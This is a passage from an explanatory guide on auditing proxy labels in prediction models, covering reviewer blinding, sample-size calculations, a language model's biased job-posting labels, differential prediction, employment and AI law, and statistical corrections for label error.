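Reviewers should not see the label or the model's prediction, since either could influence their judgment. If the audit concerns the relation between two variables, reviewers judging one should not see the other. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, tested this while checking which of 200 job postings were for remote work. The relation between the human reader's remote-work labels and pay was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden. The sample was small and the difference uncertain, but hiding the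 salary takes little effort. It does require care, because Farahat at first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, which in 6 to 12 percent of postings also removed the words that showed the job was remote.

Reviewers also need written rules. Farahat's two reviewers, a person and a language model, agreed on only 67 to 73 percent of postings at first, mostly because they differed on whether hybrid jobs counted. Anglin describes a study of teachers' questions with 74 pages of labelling instructions, which covered ambiguous questions such as "What else?" Anglin also recommends reporting how often the reviewers agreed and what training they had.

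The necessary size depends on the difference the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the label misses 30 percent of true cases in one group and 20 percent in another. The usual formula for the number of true cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With only 50 true cases per group, the chance of detecting it would be about 20 percent, so finding no difference in an audit of that size is weak evidence that none exists. Detecting a difference between 25 and 20 percent would take about 1,090 true cases per group.

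These numbers refer to true cases, which can be a small fraction of the people assessed. If 41 percent of graduates in each group are successes, as in the table, the examiners would have to assess about 700 randomly chosen graduates per group to find 290 successes. For a disease that affects 5 percent of people, doctors would have to examine 5,800 people per group to find 290 cases. The expense of assessing so many people is the main reason to consider statistical tests that need no gold standard.

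### An audit of machine-made labels

Language models can now label a million documents cheaply, and the same questions apply to their labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to assess language models used as judges. Developers commonly check a sample of the cases a model has flagged to estimate its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct.

Farahat shows that a proxy with high precision can still produce a misleading estimate. A small language model, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, labelled 35,618 American job postings as remote or not. Farahat then used the labels as a feature to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than comparable on-site jobs. About 95 percent of the postings labelled remote really were, judging by their text. But the estimated pay difference was about 9 percent, compared with about 15 percent after Farahat corrected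 the labels, so the uncorrected estimate was nearly 40 percent too low.

The error came from the remote jobs that the model missed. It failed to flag 55 percent of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and these paid about 8 percent more than the remote jobs it caught in the same part of the data. The model recognised short postings that announced remote work at the top, but it often missed a single mention in a long posting, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. It therefore put many well-paid remote jobs in the on-site group.

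To find out which errors mattered, Farahat treated the employers' marks as the truth and corrected one kind of error at a time.

| Labels used | Estimated extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|
| Employers' marks | 16.2% |
| Language model's labels | 9.0% |
| Language model's labels, false positives removed | 8.0% |
| Language model's labels, misses corrected | 16.5% |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 13.7% |

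Correcting the misses removed the bias, but removing the false positives did not reduce it. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

The corrected figure of 15 percent comes from an audit of 650 postings, both flagged and unflagged. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 21 percent, so the audit by itself doesn't rule out the original 9 percent. The case for a large bias is convincing mainly because the audit's estimate is so close to the one from the employers' marks, which the correction did not use. A larger audit or better labels would narrow the interval, but having the model label more postings would barely help.

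The employers' marks had errors too. About 86 percent of the postings that the language model seemed to have flagged wrongly were remote according to their text, but the employer had not ticked the box. About half of the postings the model missed did not mention working arrangements, so they could not have been identified as remote from the text alone. Many gave their location only as "United States", which on this site nearly always meant remote. Adding a rule for that location raised the share of remote jobs caught from 45 to 72 percent.

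This result comes from one dataset and one model far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably miss fewer jobs. Farahat also shows that false positives do more harm when the misses are random and the trait is rare. An auditor can't tell which situation applies without reading some of the unflagged cases.

### Differential prediction and its blind spot

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an admission or employment test is biased, known as differential prediction. They fit a line that predicts a criterion, such as college grades or supervisors' ratings, from test scores, and check whether the line is equally accurate for each group. A common form of the equation is

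Y = a + bX + cG + dXG

Here Y is the criterion, X is the test score, and G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If c and d are both zero, people with the same score do equally well on the criterion whatever their group. If d is zero and c is positive, a single line for everyone under-predicts the performance of people with G = 1. Friedman and colleagues' comparison of first-year grades among students with the same SAT score was a test of this kind.

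The test takes the criterion to be correct. When it isn't, the result mixes two things:

gap in the criterion at a given score = gap in true performance + gap in the criterion's error

Suppose an employer tests two equally able groups, and 10 extra points on the test go with an extra 0.2 in job performance. The test may understate the second group's ability by 10 points, and supervisors may rate its members' performance 0.2 too low.

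| Test scores for the second group | Supervisors' ratings of the second group | Gap in ratings at the same score | What the employer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0 | The test is fair (correct) |
| 10 points too low | Accurate | +0.2 | The test under-predicts for the second group (correct) |
| 10 points too low | 0.2 too low | 0 | The test is fair (wrong) |
| Accurate | 0.2 too low | −0.2 | The test over-predicts for the second group (wrong) |

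When only the ratings are biased, the employer may wrongly conclude that a fair test favours the second group, and a model that adjusts for this supposed bias will lower that group's predictions. Differential prediction is therefore useful evidence about a test only after someone has checked the criterion for bias.

### Replacing the label or abandoning the prediction

If the audit finds a better label that exists for everyone in the training data, the organisation can retrain the model and redraw the chart. If the better label exists only for a sample, that sample may still be enough to correct the predictions for each group. An organisation can also keep the label and narrow what it claims to predict. For example, a university with no good measure of student success could predict who will fail first-year mathematics and offer those students tutoring. A failing grade is a much closer measure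 of that outcome than GPA is of success.

Coston and colleagues want teams to consider abandoning the prediction from the beginning. They argue that ordinary checklists assume the model will go into use and only ask whether the team has done everything necessary first. Their own protocol asks whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and has five parts:

- **The decision.** The team describes the choice that people have to make and what would count as a good one.
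- **Construct validity.** It compares the available labels with the question for the oracle, and notes for whom they are most likely to differ.
- **Internal validity.** It gives evidence that each feature is plausibly connected to the intended outcome.
- **External validity.** It describes how the people in the training data differ from those the model will be used on. In the hotline example, a change in the law has since required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so the new calls may differ from the old ones.
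- **Trade-offs.** It states exactly what benefit it expects, such as finding warning signs in records that call workers have no time to read, and weighs this against the faults.

The protocol is only an outline, and Coston and colleagues had not yet tried it with practitioners. Its most useful feature is that managers, front-line staff and people affected by the decisions can all answer or dispute its questions. A developer working alone may not know, for example, why neighbours call the hotline.

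If an organisation abandons a model, someone still has to choose which calls to investigate, and that person may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. A fair comparison requires auditing the model and the existing process in the same way. If neither the label nor any affordable sample can show which is better, the organisation has no good grounds for claiming that the model is an improvement.

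### What the law requires

American employment law has dealt with proxies for decades. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which the playbook cites, the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system defended the minimums as proxies for strength, but they excluded far more women than men, and it could have tested strength directly.

The following year, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how an employer can justify a selection method that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex. One way is to show that the method predicts job performance. The Guidelines say that the measure of performance should represent important work behaviour or outcomes, and that employers should examine it for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. They single out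 supervisors' ratings as prone to bias. An employer who validates a hiring model against biased ratings has therefore not followed the Guidelines.

Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not change.

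The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an audit of the label. It classes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no standard for how good a proxy must be, so a developer could document a weak assumption and still argue that it had complied. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education.

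Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, or that scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the most successful group. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 36 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.9.

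The city does not require the auditor to check whether the people selected perform well in the job, or what label the developer used. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1. A tool trained on biased ratings could also have ratios close to 1 if its developer adjusted the cut-offs until each group passed at the same rate.

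## Statistical tests when the intended outcome is unobserved

An organisation that can't afford a gold-standard sample can't tell from its existing label alone how many cases the label misses. A clinic that records a disease in 12 percent of its patients, with no false positives, has a true rate of about 13 percent if its doctors detect 90 percent of cases and 24 percent if they detect half.

The range widens if healthy people can get the label too. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out the limits for a yes-or-no label. If a label marks at least a share *a* of true cases and correctly leaves out at least a share *b* of everyone else, a recorded rate *r* implies

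(r + b − 1)/b ≤ true rate ≤ r/a

If 12 percent of people have the label (r = 0.12), at least half of sick people get it (*a* = 0.5), and at least 95 percent of healthy people don't (*b* = 0.95), the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 24 percent. The values of *a* and *b* have to come from outside the data. Chen and colleagues prove that without these values, every true rate from 0 to 100 percent fits the records, because the label might be unrelated to the disease. Assuming that sick people are at least as likely as healthy people to get the label doesn't narrow the range, because both groups could still be equally likely to get it.

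Statisticians therefore either ask an easier question than how large the error is, or add an assumption about the error.

### Testing for an unwanted target

Coston asks whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. The test needs one or more permissible proxies, each a reasonable stand-in for the intended outcome, and an impermissible one, such as race or a different illness. A model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better. In Coston's law-school example, the permissible proxies are first-year GPA, GPA at graduation and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones are race and gender. The test has four steps:

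1. Set aside part of the data and use it to fit a separate curve for each outcome, which converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling. It turns a score meant to predict grades into a prediction of race as well.
2. For each remaining person, calculate the model's loss on every outcome. A common choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. An 80 percent prediction has a loss of 0.22 if it comes true and 1.61 if it doesn't.
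3. Rank each person's losses from smallest to largest, then average the rank of the impermissible outcome over everyone. With four outcomes, the average would be 2.5 if all were equally easy to predict.
4. Shuffle each person's losses among the four outcomes many times, and recalculate the average each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which the average is at least as high as the real one.

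A small p-value means the impermissible outcome is reliably harder to predict than the others on average, so the model passes. When there is only one permissible proxy, Coston instead applies a standard test to the differences in each person's loss between the two outcomes.

Running the test on several models or several impermissible outcomes increases the chance that one passes by luck. Coston uses Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With four tests and a 5 percent error rate, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. A developer who might try a fairer version of the model should include its test in the total from the start.

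### The law-school result

Coston trained a model on law-school admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year GPA would be above the median. The model passed the test for gender, with a p-value near 0, but failed it for race, with a p-value near 1. Of the four outcomes, race was the best predicted for 91 percent of people. Coston also tried adversarial training to remove information about race, but the new model failed too.

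The 91 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93 percent of the people in the data were white. After calibration, a score that contains no information would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. For a white person, the loss would be only 0.07 for race, compared with 0.69 for grades. Race would therefore be easier to predict than grades for 93 percent of people.

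Coston argues that calibrating each outcome separately prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. Calibration does prevent one distortion, since a score centred on 50 percent would otherwise look bad at predicting an outcome that applies to 93 percent of people. Without it, both models would have passed the test for race. But a very common or very rare outcome is still easier to predict after calibration. In an extra test in Coston's paper, about 8 percent of applicants were in the highest income category, and the model could barely tell them from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet for 92 percent of people, the model's loss was lower for income than for GPA.

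AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so it is a better guide here.

| Outcome | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year GPA | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPA at graduation | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model's score separates white from non-white students much better than it separates successful from unsuccessful ones, which is a good reason to worry about it. Adversarial training removed most of that difference, but the test's result did not change. There is also doubt because the version of the dataset that Coston used was missing some records, particularly of non-white applicants. If the missing non-white applicants had higher test scores than those who remained, the AUC of 0.89 is too high.

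### What passing and failing mean

Coston treats a failure as inconclusive because the test limits the chance that a model passes when it should fail, but not the chance that a sound model fails. A small sample can cause a failure, but it is an unlikely explanation for a p-value near 1, which means the difference ran in the wrong direction. Coston recommends collecting more data and then reconsidering the label, rather than adjusting the model until it passes.

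Passing the test doesn't show that the label is valid either. It provides evidence only against the impermissible outcomes that the testers listed, and all the permissible proxies may share a fault. Even a score with no information can pass for gender. If 90 percent of students pass the bar exam, 57 percent are men and half have above-median grades on each measure, gender's average rank under such a score is 2.76. A sample of a few thousand would easily distinguish that from 2.5, so the model would pass.

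Coston also tested the COMPAS risk score, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The score failed the test for being under 25, with a p-value near 1, and narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Its AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Even if the score had passed the test for race, re-arrest would still have been a doubtful measure of crime.

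### Varying the assumed error

In a sensitivity analysis, an auditor assumes a range of label errors and reports how far a conclusion moves. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for the COMPAS risk assessment tool in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. In 2016, ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and more often rated white defendants who were later re-arrested as low risk. One popular explanation was that such gaps follow from different re-arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether the gaps would disappear if white defendants re-offended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. This scenario would require 12 percent of white defendants to have re-offended without being caught.

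The effect depends on how the tool rated these hidden re-offenders. In the records, it missed 48 percent of the white defendants who were re-arrested, and it wrongly flagged 23 percent of those who were not. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical group of 1,000 white defendants, in which police re-arrest 400 people and another 120 re-offend unnoticed.

| Hidden re-offenders rated high risk | Re-offenders the tool missed | Others wrongly flagged |
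|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 29% |
| 52%, the same as for those re-arrested | 48% | 16% |
| All | 37% | 4% |

Fogliato and colleagues found that, under most assumptions about these people, the gaps between white and Black defendants were larger than the recorded gaps. Equal rates of re-offending would therefore not explain the gaps. For simplicity, their main calculation assumes no false arrests and complete records for Black defendants.

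The middle row relies on the convenient assumption that arrest was pure luck among white re-offenders. If that were true, the tool would have rated those who escaped arrest just like those who were arrested, and its recorded miss rate of 48 percent would be exactly right. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) prove this in general in *The Fragility of Fairness*, but warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They advise auditors to start with very few assumptions and add others one at a time, to see which ones affect the result most.

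Fawkes and colleagues also built software that finds the worst case for many fairness measures, and applied it to 14 common datasets. On the Adult income data, they trained a model to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5 percent of the labels were wrong and 5 percent of the population was missing, the true gap in error rates could be the largest possible. Small errors can have this effect because they may all fall on one small group. If women with high incomes make up 4 percent of a dataset, errors in 5 percent of the labels could affect all of them.

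The result means that the audit can't rule out serious unfairness without more knowledge of the errors. It doesn't mean the model is unfair, because real errors are rarely arranged that badly. Comparing how often a model selects members of each group is more robust because it doesn't use the labels, but it can't establish whether the model selected the right people.

### What fairness on a proxy implies

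An auditor may be able to infer something about the direction of the error without knowing its size. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) judge fairness as Obermeyer's team did, by whether people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. They call a proxy unbiased if it doesn't depend on group among people with the same true outcome.

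Under certain causal relations, a gap between groups on an unbiased proxy implies a gap in the true outcome. Finding no gap is less informative, because a noisy proxy can hide one. In simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap. If the proxy is biased, the usual interpretation of an audit can be the opposite of the truth, because a model that looks fair on the proxy will generally be unfair on the true outcome.

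Mhasawade and colleagues showed this with the synthetic version of the care-management data. They trained a new model to predict cost, and White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. In the hospital's own records, the two groups had nearly equal costs at the same score. Adding race as a feature largely closed the cost gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions. A developer who used costs to check for fairness would have thought the change was an improvement.

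The approach requires at least one proxy that is known to be unbiased. The researchers treated the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, although a doctor has to diagnose those conditions. They left open how to identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one.

### Models with a hidden outcome

A Bayesian measurement model includes the intended outcome as a hidden variable and describes how that outcome produces the label. The user supplies outside knowledge as priors, which are probability distributions representing how plausible different values are before seeing the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues used this kind of model to correct for undiagnosed diabetes, drawing on estimates that doctors miss 16 percent of diabetics with health insurance and 29 percent of those without.

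In the model, everyone has a hidden severity. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but they are diagnosed only if it is above a higher threshold, about 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people. The researchers chose these thresholds to match the estimated shares of missed cases. For someone with a 14 percent risk of diabetes, the chance of a diagnosis is about 12 percent with insurance and 10 percent without. Fitting the model to diagnoses reverses this calculation, so the predicted risk is about 14 percent in both cases.

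The survey included blood tests, so the researchers could check their results. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, while the measurement model's predictions closely matched the true rates for both insured and uninsured people. It did about as well as a model trained on the blood tests. The accuracy of yes-or-no predictions rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 percent, because a slightly higher risk estimate rarely moves someone across the cutoff. The better risk estimates would matter to a clinic that offers testing to people above a certain risk.

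This was a favourable test because the estimates of missed cases came from the same national survey. A hospital with different patients may have no such estimates. The model also assumes that nobody is diagnosed by mistake and that doctors miss fewer cases among people at higher risk. For an uninsured person with a 50 percent risk, the bar of 0.38 implies that doctors would miss about 19 percent of cases, a figure that diagnoses alone can't confirm.

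Mikhaeil and colleagues show where the data run out with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' example of arrests and neighbourhood policing. The arrest data reveal only the total association between policing and arrests, which is

direct effect of policing + (link between policing and behaviour × effect of behaviour on arrests)

A total of 0.40 could mean a direct effect of 0.40 and no link with behaviour. If behaviour affects arrests with a strength of 0.4, it could also mean a direct effect of 0.32 and a link of 0.2, because 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40. We can't tell which is true from arrest records, however many we collect.

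When the researchers centred their priors on the true values, the measurement model predicted behaviour better than either ordinary model, and its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. When they assumed the wrong link between policing and behaviour, the model became less accurate and its errors again varied with neighbourhood. If the link is unknown, they recommend trying a range of values and reporting how much the predictions change.

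### Combining several imperfect labels

A second label can help estimate the errors in the first if their errors are independent. Suppose a clinic records a disease in 12 percent of people, a screening campaign finds it in 10 percent, and 6 percent appear in both. If neither records the disease in healthy people, the clinic found 6 of the campaign's 10 cases, which suggests that it detects 60 percent of cases and that the true rate is 20 percent. But people who avoid the clinic may also avoid the campaign. The overlap might then be 8 percent, and the same calculation would underestimate the true rate as 15 percent.

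Two labels are not enough to estimate the true rate if healthy people can also get them. There are five unknowns (the true rate and two error rates for each label), but the combinations of two yes-or-no labels provide only three independent numbers. Three labels provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. If their errors are independent and each label is better than chance, a statistician can solve for the true rate without any verified cases. Dawid and Skene used this idea in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human raters.

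*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) adapts it for researchers who use language models to label texts and then study how those labels relate to other variables. Some texts are confusing enough to mislead every model, so the models' errors are rarely independent across a collection. The method requires errors to be independent only among texts with similar recorded features, such as length, difficulty and content. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts at random. With four or more labels, a researcher can test whether the extra data fit the assumption. This test can provide evidence against independence but can't prove it.

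Chen and colleagues reject the assumption for language models, because developers train them with similar methods on much of the same text. They instead ask for a minimum accuracy for each model, checked against outside evidence, and report a range. In an example with three models that labelled toxic comments, using each model's own minimum accuracy produced a range about half as wide as counting votes did. Their approach is safer when a shared cause of error is likely, as with medical records that all depend on a visit to a doctor.

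### Correcting the training for label error

An organisation that has estimates of its label's error rates can use them in training, most simply by reweighting. If a label misses 40 percent of true cases and has no false positives, each labelled case represents about 1.67 true cases (1/0.6). If 12 people in 100 are labelled, giving each of them a weight of 1.67 and reducing everyone else's weight to keep the total at 100 produces the correct estimate of 20 cases. The same weights are wrong for groups with a different true rate. In a group with a true rate of 50 percent, they produce an estimate of about 44 percent.

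Noise-corrected training avoids that problem by changing the loss. Let *m* be the share of true cases the label misses and *f* the share of other people it marks by mistake. For each person, L₁ is the model's loss if the person is a true case, and L₀ is the loss if not. Training then uses

loss for a labelled person = [(1 − f)L₁ − mL₀] / (1 − f − m)

loss for an unlabelled person = [(1 − m)L₀ − fL₁] / (1 − f − m)

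With m = 0.4 and f = 0, a labelled person contributes 1.67L₁ − 0.67L₀ and an unlabelled person contributes L₀. If 12 of 100 people have the label, the total is 20L₁ + 80L₀, the same as with the correct labels. This works at every level of risk, as long as the error rates are right and don't vary with the features.

A correction based on a wrong guess about the error can do more harm than no correction. The table shows estimates for a group whose true rate is 20 percent and whose recorded rate is 12 percent.

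| Assumed detection rate | Estimated true rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 12% | −8 points |
| 80% | 15% | −5 points |
| 60% (correct) | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 24% | +4 points |
| 40% | 30% | +10 points |

Using one correction for two groups can also widen the gap between them. In another group with the same true rate, the label might detect 90 percent of cases and record a rate of 18 percent. The detection rate across both groups is 75 percent. Dividing both recorded rates by 0.75 gives 24 and 16 percent. This makes the overall average correct but increases the false gap from 6 points to 8. Fairness constraints can fail for a similar reason. *GFLC* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis by Wang, Liu and Levy, which found that enforcing parity between groups while ignoring differences in their label errors can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

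The decision a model informs may also change the error rates. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) compared the cost label with patients' medical need in the care-management data.

| Patients | Low need, but marked by cost | High need, but missed by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled in the program | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

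Guerdan and colleagues think that patients enrolled in the program get closer supervision, which raises their costs regardless of need. To predict need without the program, they train only on patients who were not enrolled and use those patients' error rates. They also weight these patients to resemble the whole population, which is valid only if the recorded features capture everything that influenced both enrolment and health. In their experiments, correcting only for label error or only for the program's effects left models with serious faults.

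Error rates this high make the correction fragile. If half of some set of unenrolled patients have the cost label, the estimated share with high need is

(0.50 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37 − 0.39) = 54%

If the assumed false-positive rate were 32 percent instead of 37, the estimate would be 62 percent. If the assumed rate were 42 percent, the estimate would also be 42 percent. A 5-point error in the assumed rate therefore changes the estimate by 8 to 12 points.

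*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes correcting label bias without true labels or a known bias as a crucial unmet need. Guerdan and colleagues partly address this need by using people whose true risk is known from other evidence. If doctors are sure that certain patients need no extra care, the share of those patients whom the cost label marks as needing it estimates the false-positive rate. This works only if those patients can be identified without relying on the label and the label errs at the same rate for them as for everyone else.
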